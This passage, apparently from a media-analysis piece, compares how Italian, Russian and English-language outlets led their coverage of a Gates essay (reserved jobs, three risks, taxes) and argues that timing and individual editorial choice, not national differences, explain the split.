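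Much of the difference between Italian and Russian coverage is due to timing. All three Italian items appeared within five days of the essay, when the news was about jobs and taxes. Half of the Russian items came later, after Gates had started discussing biological weapons in interviews.

BFM.ru led with three risks on 26 August, and Micocci led with reserved professions the next day. Dates can't explain the difference. But English-language outlets divided in the same way. On the day of the essay, The Next Web put the reserved jobs in its headline, while Pringle wrote one article for Fortune about the three risks and another about the tax. Since one reporter found two leads in the essay on the same day, there is little need for a national explanation of why editors in Milan and Moscow chose differently.
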